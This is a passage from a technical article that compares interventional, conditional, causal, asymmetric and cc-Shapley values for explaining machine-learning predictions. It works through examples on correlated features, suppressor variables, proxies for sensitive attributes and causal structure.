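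Conditional values also make it hard to tell whether a model uses a feature or only another feature correlated with it. The models 3·x₁ and 1.5·x₂ each use only one feature, and at (5, 12) both predictions are 3 above average. With a correlation of 0.8, both models have conditional values of 0.6 for x₁ and 2.4 for x₂, so an auditor who saw only this one explanation could not tell which feature the model used. The interventional values are 3 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 3 for the second. The two models' conditional values match exactly only when x₂ is twice as far from its mean as x₁.

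Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, likewise warn that correlation can make conditional values give similar credit to two features when the model uses only one. Blöbaum and Minorics co-wrote the original causal argument and still hold that fixing a feature means intervening on it. But they now concede that interventional values can also mislead, because these values depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

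## The case for conditional values

Supporters of conditional values treat v(S) as the best guess someone could make of the model's prediction if they knew only the features in S. Suppose a model predicts medical costs from height and weight. If most people were told that a person is 195 cm tall, they would assume an above-average weight. The conditional value function similarly averages the model's predictions over the weights of people that tall, while the interventional one averages over the weights of people of all heights.

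### The best guess from partial information

Aas and colleagues require v(S) to resemble the prediction as closely as the known features allow, and choose the conditional expectation because it minimises squared error. Let c be any guess based on the known values xₛ. Among cases that share those values, its mean squared error is

E[ (f(X) − c)² | Xₛ = xₛ ] = Var( f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ) + ( c − E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ] )²

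The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only if c is the conditional expectation. Minimising the absolute error instead would give the conditional median, which Aas and colleagues accept as a possible alternative.

The table shows the mean squared error of both kinds of guess in the running example, where the model is 3·x₁ + x₂ and the two features have a correlation of 0.8.

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
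|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| x₂ | 3.24 | 9 |
| x₁ | 0.36 | 1 |

With a correlation of −0.8, the error with nothing known falls to 5.2, but the interventional error with x₂ known is still 9, so learning x₂ makes the interventional guess worse. The conditional error with x₂ known is again 3.24, and learning a feature never increases the conditional error on average.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) apply the same argument to agents that learn from rewards. When an agent can see only some features of its situation, they average its action probabilities over the situations that share those features. They prove that no other rule based on the same features approximates the agent's full behaviour with a lower mean squared error.

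These results show that the conditional expectation is the best guess, but they don't show that v(S) should be a guess. Janzing and colleagues want v(S) to measure the effect of setting some of the model's inputs, so its accuracy as a guess doesn't matter for their purpose.

### Inputs that cannot occur

The second argument is that interventional values can depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. Combining one person's height with another's weight can produce someone who is 195 cm tall and weighs 45 kg. If the training data contain nobody like that, the model never had to learn a sensible output for such a person, but its output still enters the average. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and consider it the clearest reason to avoid interventional values. The "data manifold" is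 the region where realistic inputs lie.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If black is the baseline, the explanation for a photograph of a dog may largely reflect how the classifier handles blacked-out pixels.

Frye and colleagues tested the problem on an outlier detector. Each artificial case had 20 features, normally all noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The detector classified every case correctly, and an explanation of an outlier counted as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions. About a quarter of the interventional explanations failed at low noise, and two thirds failed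 at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed much less often. The interventional method mixes features from different cases and so creates new outliers, which the detector flagged even though they had nothing to do with the case being explained. However, Frye and colleagues calculated the conditional values from the known distributions, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.

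A related problem arose with real measurements of abalone, a type of shellfish, which include three lengths and four weights that are tightly correlated. Averaging a feature's attributions for the correct class over the dataset measures its share of the model's accuracy. One feature had a large negative interventional average, as if it made the model less accurate. The conditional averages were all positive.

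Dishonest developers can exploit interventional values' dependence on unrealistic inputs. Taufiq and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues on models that rely entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs. Slack and colleagues reduced the feature's interventional attribution to zero by changing the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. This manipulation does not affect conditional values, because they use the model's outputs only on realistic inputs.

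A linear model applies the same formula to every input, so it cannot behave erratically on unusual ones. But when two features are almost identical, the data provide very little information about how to divide the weight between them, and interventional values depend on that division.

### Near-duplicate features

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two measurements of the same quantity, both standardised, that typically differ by only 0.001. Consider two models:

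A: 100·x₁ − 99·x₂

B: 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂

Model A equals model B plus 99.5·(x₁ − x₂). On real data, this extra term is typically about 0.1, while the predictions have a standard deviation of about 1, so the two models make similar predictions. But their interventional values are very different. Model A's are 100·z₁ and −99·z₂, and model B's are 0.5·z₁ and 0.5·z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the features' deviations from their means.

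For the conditional values, take the earlier formula for two jointly normal features:

φ₁ = w₁·z₁ + ½·ρ·(w₂·z₁ − w₁·z₂)

As the features become identical, ρ approaches 1 and z₁ and z₂ approach a common value z, so

φ₁ → w₁·z + ½·(w₂ − w₁)·z = ½·(w₁ + w₂)·z

φ₂ has the same limit. In both models, each feature's conditional value approaches ½·z, because the limit depends on the weights only through their sum, which is 1. The table gives the values at the input (1, 0.999).

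| Model | Prediction minus average | Interventional: x₁, x₂ | Conditional: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 100, −98.90 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

The features must be very similar for this to happen. With a correlation of 0.9, model A's conditional values at (1, 1) would be 10.45 and −9.45. But the two models' predictions would then typically differ by about 44, so there would be no reason to expect similar explanations.

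Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove a limit on how much conditional values can differ between any two models. The squared difference between the models' conditional values, summed over features and averaged over the data, is never greater than the mean squared difference between their predictions. Interventional values have no such guarantee when features are dependent.

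In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the reasons for the decision, so stable explanations matter to a lender that regularly retrains its model. If retraining changes the weights of two near-duplicate features but hardly changes any prediction, the reasons based on interventional values could change completely while those based on conditional values stay almost the same.

Supporters of interventional values can reply that models A and B differ. If the second instrument failed and recorded 0 instead of 0.999, model A's output would jump from 1.1 to 100, while model B's would fall from 1 to 0.5. This danger is visible in the interventional values of 100 and −98.90 but not in the conditional values. Which explanation is more useful therefore depends partly on whether the two features could diverge when the model is in use.

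### Proxies for a sensitive attribute

A model can depend on a sensitive attribute it never receives if other features reveal it. Suppose x₁ is the sensitive attribute and x₂ is an almost perfect proxy for it. The models 3·x₁ and 3·x₂ then make almost the same prediction for each person. The interventional value of x₁ is 3·z in the first model and zero in the second, so replacing the attribute with its proxy makes the model look fair. The conditional value of x₁ is about 1.5·z in both models.

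Frye and colleagues show that any model can be rewritten so that the interventional value of sex is zero, provided sex can be calculated from the other features. The new model replaces sex with that calculation. It gives the same outputs for all realistic inputs, so it has the same bias.

They demonstrated the effect using records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for any change in its output when only the person's recorded sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. The average interventional value of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

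Chen and colleagues used a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, with health-survey data on about 25,500 people. The model didn't include body mass index (weight relative to height), but when they added it to the list of features to explain, its conditional Shapley value wasn't zero.

A nonzero conditional value for a sensitive attribute can only be a reason to investigate, because it shows that the attribute helps to predict the model's output, but not why. Sex would also have a nonzero conditional value in a model that used only a legitimate job requirement, if men and women met that requirement at different rates. The auditor also needs to know the sensitive attribute for the people in the data, even though the model doesn't use it.

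### Credit for features the model ignores

The main objection to conditional values is that they violate the Dummy axiom by giving credit to features the model doesn't use. Frye et al. and Beechey et al. reply that these values measure how much the model depends on the information in a feature, whether or not the feature appears in the model's formula.

If a model predicts the true probability of an outcome, its conditional v(S) is the probability of that outcome given the features in S. The attributions then describe how the features predict the outcome itself. Frye and colleagues checked this with a model that used ten yes-or-no features, such as whether someone had taken ecstasy, to predict whether they had ever taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and credited each feature with its average contribution to accuracy. These credits agreed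 with the original model's conditional values, which they had computed without retraining it.

This answers the objection for readers who want to know what a feature reveals, but not for those who want to know what would happen if it changed.

Sharing credit among correlated features can also make an important quantity look unimportant. If ten columns record almost the same thing, each receives about a tenth of the credit, and a less important but independent feature may rank above them all. Aas and colleagues therefore group correlated features and report the total for each group. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that a group's interventional and conditional totals are equal if the groups are independent of one another and the model has no interactions between groups. In the near-duplicate example, the pair's total for model A is 1.10 with either interventional or conditional values.

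Real groups are rarely fully independent. Aas and colleagues sorted 28 features of a mortgage-default model into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most according to their conditional estimates and lowered it most according to the interventional values.

### Estimating the conditional expectations

The other main objection is that, in practice, errors in the estimated dependence between features carry over into the conditional values. Taufiq and colleagues argue that training a second model to estimate the conditional expectations is even harder than training the model being explained.

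Most software avoids the problem by calculating only interventional values, according to Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, which describes an R package for conditional values and its Python version, shaprpy. An older variant of TreeSHAP tries to estimate conditional values, but they report that it is often severely biased. Their own package offers several methods:

| Method | How it estimates v(S) |
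|---|---|
| Empirical | Averages over training rows, with more weight on rows that closely match the known features |
| Gaussian | Assumes joint normality and draws the absent features using the means and covariances |
| Gaussian copula | Keeps each feature's own distribution but models the dependence between features as normal |
| Conditional inference trees | Sorts training rows by the known features and samples from rows in the same group as the input |
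| Autoencoder | Trains one neural network to fill in any set of missing features |
| Frequency counts | Calculates the probabilities directly when every feature is a category |
| Separate regressions | Fits a new model for each coalition, predicting the original model's output from the known features |
| Surrogate regression | Fits one model for all coalitions, with an input that indicates which features are known |

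The regression methods work because the conditional expectation is the function that minimises expected squared error. In the running example, regressing the model's output on x₁ alone gives a slope of 3.8, because x₂ rises by 0.8 on average when x₁ rises by 1. At x₁ = 5, the fitted line gives 22 + 3.8 = 25.8, which is the conditional v({1}). Regressing on x₂ alone gives a slope of 3.4 and a value of 28.8 at x₂ = 12. Ordinary linear regression is therefore enough to estimate the conditional values for a linear model with jointly normal features.

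The empirical method works poorly when many features are known, because few training rows match on all of them. Accepting looser matches provides more rows but gradually removes the dependence the method is meant to capture. Aas and colleagues suggest using the empirical method when up to three features are known, and a Gaussian or copula method when more are known.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) recommends methods that assume a particular distribution, such as the Gaussian, when the features nearly follow it. Otherwise, it suggests either a method that learns to generate the absent features, such as the autoencoder, or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Regressions are often slow to train but then explain predictions quickly, while sampling methods tend to be the reverse.

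An analyst can compare methods without knowing the true conditional values. Jullum and colleagues use the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and the estimated v(S), averaged over inputs and coalitions. The true conditional expectation has the lowest possible score. In the running example, the average score over the two coalitions with one known feature is 1.8 for the exact conditional function and 5 for the interventional one. With real data, that minimum is usually unknown, so an analyst can tell which method is better but not how close it is to the truth. Errors in different coalitions can also cancel in the Shapley formula, so a lower score doesn't guarantee better attributions.

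The drug data had only ten binary features, so Frye and colleagues could calculate the best possible score, 0.0436. Their surrogate regression scored 0.0441, their autoencoder 0.0536, and the interventional function 0.0634. This suggests that the surrogate can be very accurate, at least when the features are few and binary.

Small estimation errors matter most when the model has large, opposing weights. At the input (1, 1), the conditional value of x₁ in model A is 100 − 99.5·ρ, which is close to 0.5 when the features are near-duplicates. A method that took the correlation to be 0.99 would give about 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. The ordinary sample correlation would be precise enough here, because its sampling error shrinks as the features become more alike. But a method that averages over rows that only loosely match the input could easily make an error of this size.

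## The case that neither value suffices without causal knowledge

Two features can be correlated because the first influences the second, because the second influences the first, or because something else influences both. Neither the interventional nor the conditional Shapley value depends on which of these is true. Heskes and colleagues argue that an explanation should, because people tend to understand explanations in terms of causes.

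Their main example is a linear model that ignores one of its two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = β·x₂

Both features have mean zero, and the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is α·x₁. If x₁ is the season and x₂ the temperature, the model could be predicting how many bicycles people will rent in a city. There are three plausible ways to divide the prediction:

| Division | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only | 0 | β·x₂ |
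| Even split | ½·α·β·x₁ | β·x₂ − ½·α·β·x₁ |
| Root cause | α·β·x₁ | β·x₂ − α·β·x₁ |

The disputed amount is α·β·x₁, the model's expected prediction given only the season. Interventional values give all of it to x₂, and conditional values split it evenly. The third division gives all of it to x₁, on the grounds that the season determines the temperature.

The same correlation could have a different origin. Obesity and sleep apnoea, for example, might share a genetic cause, or each might make the other worse. Heskes and colleagues construct their cases so that the two features have the same joint distribution in each, which makes it impossible to tell the cases apart from data on the features alone.

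### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues propose a value function that sets the known features by intervention:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ]

They intervene on the features in the world, whereas Janzing and colleagues intervene on the model's inputs. Changing the season would therefore also change the temperature, but not the other way around.

If x₁ causes x₂, then v({1}) is α·β·x₁, while v({2}) and v({1,2}) are both β·x₂. Feature x₁ adds α·β·x₁ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its causal Shapley value is ½·α·β·x₁, the even split. If x₂ causes x₁ instead, setting x₁ leaves x₂ at its mean, so v({1}) and the causal Shapley value of x₁ are both zero.

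The running example, 3·x₁ + x₂ at the input (5, 12) with a correlation of 0.8, shows how much can depend on the causal structure:

| Source of the correlation | v({1}) | v({2}) | Causal values: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ influences x₂ | 25.8 | 24 | 3.4, 1.6 |
| x₂ influences x₁ | 25 | 28.8 | 0.6, 4.4 |
| Common cause | 25 | 24 | 3, 2 |
| Mutual influence | 25.8 | 28.8 | 1, 4 |

Every row uses the same model, input and feature distribution. The third row contains the interventional values and the last row the conditional ones. Heskes and colleagues prove that, in general, causal values equal interventional values if every dependence comes from a common cause, and conditional values if every dependence comes from mutual influence. Anyone who reads interventional or conditional values as statements about causes in the world therefore assumes one of these structures.

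Causal values can also be separated into direct and indirect effects. Of the 3.4 credited to x₁ in the first row, 3 comes from its own term in the model and 0.4 from its influence on x₂. Interventional values contain only direct effects.

To illustrate the method, Heskes and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared a day in October with a day in December. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional values were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. The causal values also gave weight to the season, and so distinguished a cool autumn day from a mild winter one. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural because people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal. They add that user studies still need to test whether practitioners find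 such explanations useful.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal, keep the conditional value function but use causal knowledge to average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₁ influences x₂, only one order is left, and x₁ receives α·β·x₁, the root-cause division. In the running example, this gives 3.8 and 1.2, as in Rozenfeld's analysis. The method does not satisfy Shapley's symmetry property but satisfies the other three.

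When two features share a common cause, neither has to come first, so the method averages over both orders and returns the conditional values. In the example with β·x₂, it then credits x₁ with an influence that x₁ does not have.

Asymmetric values can also change abruptly when the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present, and 0 otherwise. With both orders allowed, each feature receives ¼ when the output is 1. If the analyst declares that x₁ comes before x₂, the attributions become 0 and ½, even though the features are still independent. This does not happen in additive models with independent features, because each feature adds the same amount in every order.

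Heskes and colleagues nevertheless think asymmetric values may be preferable when events have a clear order in time, since people then tend to assign credit or blame to the root cause.

#### Genes and tumour stage

In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) used gene activity, tumour stage, age, sex and tumour location to predict how long each of 845 patients with colorectal cancer would survive without a relapse. They assumed that genes influence tumour stage and not the reverse.

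They measured accuracy with the C-index, which is roughly the proportion of pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, and their best model scored 0.754. Retraining it without any genetic information lowered the score only to 0.731, as if the genes hardly mattered. But tumour stage carries some of the same information, so it can partly stand in for the genes. Shapley values divide the 0.254 by which the full model beats guessing:

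| Feature | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, sex and location | 0.033 | 0.019 |

The genes' share rises from about half to about two thirds because the analysis relies on the untested assumption that genes precede tumour stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues show that, in a linear model with one gene variable and one stage variable, the gene's asymmetric value equals its total effect in a standard mediation analysis, which is its direct effect plus its effect through the stage. But they warn against reading asymmetric values causally without further assumptions.

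### Suppressor variables

A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can use a patient's age to compare their reading with what is normal for that age.

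The simplest case has a signal z and a disturbance d, which are independent and standard normal. The features and the outcome y are

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

y = z

The model x₁ − x₂ predicts y exactly, although x₂ is independent of y. Its interventional Shapley values are x₁ and −x₂. For the conditional values, one needs the expected value of x₂ given x₁, which is x₁/2 because the signal and the disturbance contribute equally to the variance of x₁. The expected value of x₁ given x₂ is x₂. Therefore

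v({1}) = x₁ − x₁/2 = x₁/2

v({2}) = x₂ − x₂ = 0

v({1,2}) = x₁ − x₂

and the conditional value of x₂ is

φ₂ = ½·0 + ½·(x₁ − x₂ − x₁/2) = ½·(x₁/2 − x₂)

If the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 2, the input is (3, 2) and the prediction is 1. The interventional values are 3 and −2, and the conditional values are 1.25 and −0.25. Knowing x₂ alone doesn't change the expected prediction, so its conditional value comes entirely from the order in which x₁ is known first.

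*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a similar example in which the signal is either −1 or 1. Most of the methods studied gave the suppressor a nonzero attribution, including integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP. The paper proposes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

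Haufe and colleagues argue that people rely on this property whenever they use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or decide what to change in the world. A doctor who saw a large attribution for age might conclude that age is a risk factor, or might reject a sound model because age isn't a risk factor. Haufe and colleagues add that interpreting a model's weights requires knowing how its features are related. In the example above, the weights 1 and −1 remove noise, but with independent features the same weights would combine two separate pieces of information.

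Some simpler measures do give the suppressor zero. For example, the covariance between a feature and the model's output is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But measures computed one feature at a time can miss joint effects. If an outcome is the product of two independent features that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, neither feature alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it.

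*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that SHAP and many other methods failed to reject suppressors in simulations. It also notes that the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

### cc-Shapley

Causal Shapley values do not solve the suppressor problem. In the example, x₂ influences x₁, so setting x₂ changes both features and leaves the expected prediction at zero. Setting x₁ leaves the mean of x₂ at zero, so v({1}) is x₁. The causal value of x₂ is then −½·x₂, or −1 at the input (3, 2).

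*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows the same problem in a simulated test for diabetes. Some patients have eaten breakfast, and both diabetes and a large breakfast raise blood glucose. Among patients with high glucose, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast accounts for some of the glucose. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative attribution, which a reader could easily misread as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

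This effect is called collider bias. It can arise when two independent causes have a common effect and one observes that effect. To avoid it, Martin and Haufe observe the feature they are evaluating but set the features in S by intervention. In the Shapley formula, they replace the contribution of feature i with

E[ Y | xᵢ, do(Xₛ = xₛ) ] − E[ Y | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ]

where Y is the actual outcome and not the model's output. In the suppressor example, observing that x₁ is 3 makes x₂ informative about y, but setting x₁ to 3 does not, because x₁ then no longer depends on either the signal or the disturbance. The suppressor therefore receives zero. The table compares the methods at the input (3, 2), where the prediction is 1.

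| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Conditional | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Causal | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Asymmetric | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley gives zero to every feature that has no connection to the outcome in the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. But the attributions need not add up to the prediction, as the last row shows.

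Asymmetric Shapley values also give the suppressor zero, but Martin and Haufe consider them inconsistent. Suppose a feature is linked to the outcome only through an intermediate variable that is also in the model. The feature receives credit if it influences the outcome, but none if the outcome influences it, because the intermediate variable then has to come before it in the ordering.

In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed this. Martin and Haufe also tested the method on real protein measurements. Ordinary values gave one protein a mixed or negative relevance, while cc-Shapley preserved the slightly positive association the protein had when considered alone. The protein result is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct attributions for the proteins.

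### Problems with both value functions

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), calls the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22". Interventional values again rely on impossible inputs. If a dataset includes the product of two features as a third feature, drawing the third independently of the other two will almost always give a value that isn't their product.

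The problem with conditional values is that they depend on which features the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this by adding an exact copy of one feature. In the running example, a copy of x₂ would lower the conditional value of x₁ from 1 to 0.07, while x₂ and its copy would receive 2.47 each. The predictions would not change, but x₁ would come after x₂ or its copy in two thirds of the orders instead of half, and in those orders it adds −1.8. If x₂ were a sensitive attribute and its copy a harmless-looking substitute, two audits of the same model could reach different conclusions.

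Kumar and colleagues say that asymmetric values would solve this problem if the copy were known to be an effect of the original. The copy would then receive zero. But if the permitted orders have equal weight, x₁ would still receive 0.07, because x₂ comes before it in two of the three permitted orders.

They also describe a problem unrelated to correlation. Suppose a model has one standard normal feature, x, and outputs 2 − (x − 1)². At x = 1 the output is 2, and the average output is 0, so the feature's attribution is 2 in either version. The output is already at its maximum, so increasing x would lower it, but someone who wanted a higher output might take the positive attribution as a reason to increase x.

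Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values match intuition for linear models with independent features, but conclude that the values are poorly suited to measuring feature importance in general. They recommend developing methods for specific uses instead.

### When the causal graph is unknown

The most practical objection to causal methods is that analysts rarely know the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues call the requirement for a complete causal model "hardly realistic". Their method needs only a partial causal order of groups of features and, for each group, a judgement about whether its features are correlated because they share a common cause or because they influence each other. For the bicycle data, they placed the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather.

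Even this much causal knowledge may be unavailable. Van de Wiel and colleagues chose asymmetric values over causal ones partly because they did not know why genes were correlated with features such as age. They note that such knowledge is often missing in clinical prediction, and that the correlations may come from a mixture of common causes and mutual influence. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that asymmetric values are sensitive to the amount of prior knowledge.

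Data can sometimes reveal the direction of influence. Martin and Haufe used an algorithm to infer the causal graphs of 3,000 simulated linear systems, but the algorithm requires noise that is not normally distributed. For two jointly normal features, as in the running example, both directions fit the data equally well. cc-Shapley also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and it requires two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features.

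An analyst who is unsure of the graph can report results for several. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* describes a study of COVID-19 and socioeconomic conditions that considered three plausible partial graphs. Reporting several results shows the uncertainty but may not settle the question. In the running example, the causal value of x₁ ranges from 0.6 to 3.4, and x₁ ranks first under two of the four structures and second under the other two.

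### Explaining a model or explaining the world

Supporters of interventional values can reply that an attribution of −x₂ for the suppressor is correct, because the model does subtract x₂. Entering a value for x₂ that is 1 higher lowers the output by 1, whether or not x₂ has anything to do with y. If the disturbance rises by 1, both features rise and the output stays the same. The interventional value is meant to describe only the first kind of change.

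A zero attribution can also mislead. Because cc-Shapley gives x₂ zero, a developer might remove x₂ from the model. The best prediction from x₁ alone, x₁/2, has a mean squared error of ½, while the original model has an error of zero. Martin and Haufe state that their method describes how features relate to the outcome, not how a particular model works. Two models trained on the same data would receive the same cc-Shapley values, even if only one used x₂. They mention that one could apply the method to a model's output instead, but they prefer to explain the outcome.

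Haufe and colleagues respond that explaining only the model's function isn't enough for most of the purposes people want explanations for. They discuss a bank that uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. An explanation of the model can show an applicant which changes would improve the prediction. Whether those changes would also make repayment more likely, as people usually assume, depends on what causes people to repay, which the model's formula does not reveal.

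## Three questions that divide the positions, and the evidence on each

Researchers disagree about whether a feature that a model ignores can deserve credit, whether unrealistic inputs distort an explanation, and which of the two Shapley values better identifies what drives an outcome. They have run experiments on all three questions, many in 2019 and 2020. Several of the early experiments measured success against one of the two Shapley values, which largely decided the result in advance.

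### Should an unused feature receive credit?

In 2020, Chen and colleagues compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on their linear model of five-year mortality, which uses four features but not body mass index. The interventional values followed the model's weights and were zero for body mass index. The conditional values of the four features differed slightly from these because the features are correlated. When they also explained body mass index, the conditional values gave it credit and the importance of the other features fell.

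Both results follow from the definitions, so the mortality data cannot show whether attributions should satisfy the Dummy axiom, which rules out this credit. That depends on what people want to use the attributions for.

Shapley values could help rejected loan applicants lower their predicted risk. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means, one at a time, starting with the top feature. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

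For a linear model, the interventional ranking could not have lost. Setting feature i to its mean lowers the log-odds by

wᵢ·xᵢ − wᵢ·E[Xᵢ] = wᵢ·(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

which is the feature's interventional value. After k changes, the total reduction is the sum of k interventional values, and no set of k features has a larger sum than the k with the highest values. In the running example, 3·x₁ + x₂ at (5, 12) with a correlation of 0.8, the interventional ranking starts with x₁ and lowers the prediction by 3. The conditional ranking starts with x₂ and lowers it by 2. After both changes, the reduction is 5 either way.

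The experiment is still a useful measure of how much an applicant would lose by following the conditional ranking on real data. But it changes the model's inputs one at a time, and a person's action may change several together. If x₂ influences x₁ in the world, lowering x₂ by 2 also lowers x₁ by 1.6, and the prediction falls by 6.8. Changing x₁ to its mean lowers the prediction by only 3, so the applicant should start with x₂ after all.

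Other uses favour crediting unused features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, simulate data in which they know which features drive the outcome. Some drivers have a proxy, a correlated feature that plays no part in the outcome. Others come in redundant pairs, and the outcome depends on each pair's average. The table applies their definitions to a linear outcome in which each driver, or each pair's average, has a weight of 1 and the correlation within pairs is 0.9. The numbers are contributions to the outcome's variance.

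| Feature | Used alone | Lost if left out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with a proxy | 1 | 0.19 | 0.595 |
| Its proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Each member of a redundant pair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 |

The Shapley column uses conditional Shapley values, and it gives the proxy almost as much credit as each real driver in a redundant pair. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen argue that this is not an error, because the proxy carries predictive information. The middle column correctly gives the proxy zero credit, but it also gives almost none to two features that drive the outcome.

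They recommend choosing the measure based on the decision. The value of a feature used alone suits someone looking for a cheap measurement to replace an expensive one. The loss from leaving a feature out suits someone deciding whether to collect it in addition to the rest. They recommend Shapley values when several correlated measurements record the same thing and the analyst has to divide credit among them.

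In a simulation by van de Wiel and colleagues, a gene variable, G, affects the outcome partly through another variable, D. The interventional shares of explained variance were 0.11 for G and 0.66 for D, which matched the regression but ignored G's indirect effect. The conditional shares were 0.25 and 0.50, and the asymmetric shares, which put G before D, were 0.48 and 0.26. A covariate with an interventional share of 0.00 received 0.02 and 0.04 under the other two methods. The right method depends on whether the reader wants to know how the regression works or how much the genes matter to the outcome.

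### Do unrealistic inputs matter when the model is additive?

Interventional Shapley values are computed from inputs that combine features from different cases, and critics object that the model's output for such inputs may be meaningless. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) used simple examples to show that methods that shuffle features can mislead, and found that extrapolation by flexible models was a significant source of error. Kumar and colleagues extended the objection to interventional Shapley values. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reported that restricting the shuffling greatly improved the identification of important variables, and listed SHAP among the methods that suffer from extrapolation.

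For an additive model, the objection fails. The interventional value function is

v(S) = c + Σ over j in S of gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ over j not in S of E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)]

Each term gⱼ takes only one feature. The formula evaluates gⱼ at the input's own value, xⱼ, and at the values that feature j takes in the data, so it doesn't depend on how the model behaves when two values occur together. Software may still create artificial inputs to compute v(S), but for an additive model the result is the same as averaging each term separately over real cases.

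Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. Suppose a model gives 2 points for being 16 or over and 3 points for having a licence. In the data, 20% of people are under 16, 30% are older without a licence, and 50% are older with one. The average score is 3.1, and a licence holder scores 5.

To find v({licence}), the interventional method gives everyone a licence, including the children, who then score 3. No licensed child exists, but the model also uses both terms of that score for real people: 0 points for being under 16 and 3 for having a licence. A second model gives the same score to every real person but would give a licensed child 103 points. The table shows how each model's score for a licence holder divides between age and licence.

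| Model | Interventional: age, licence | Conditional: age, licence |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.4, 1.5 | 0.39, 1.51 |
| 103 points for a licensed child | −9.6, 11.5 | 0.39, 1.51 |

The second model makes the interventional values absurd, even though no real person's score has changed. But it isn't additive, because a licence adds 103 points for a child and 3 for an adult. An additive model can't get the score for licensed children wrong without also changing the scores of other people.

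The same reasoning applies to Kumar and colleagues' example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Drawing the columns independently creates impossible inputs, but if the model is linear in the three columns, the interventional value of the third is still its weight times its distance from its mean. The reasoning also applies to the variant that draws each absent feature separately, which creates even more unrealistic inputs. On an additive model, this variant gives exactly the interventional values, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related. Analysts rated this variant the clearest in the human study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*.

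The argument requires the model to be additive on the scale being explained. A logistic regression is additive in its log-odds but not in its probabilities. A flexible model trained on additive data usually contains small interactions, so it doesn't fully meet the requirement.

#### Poorly determined weights

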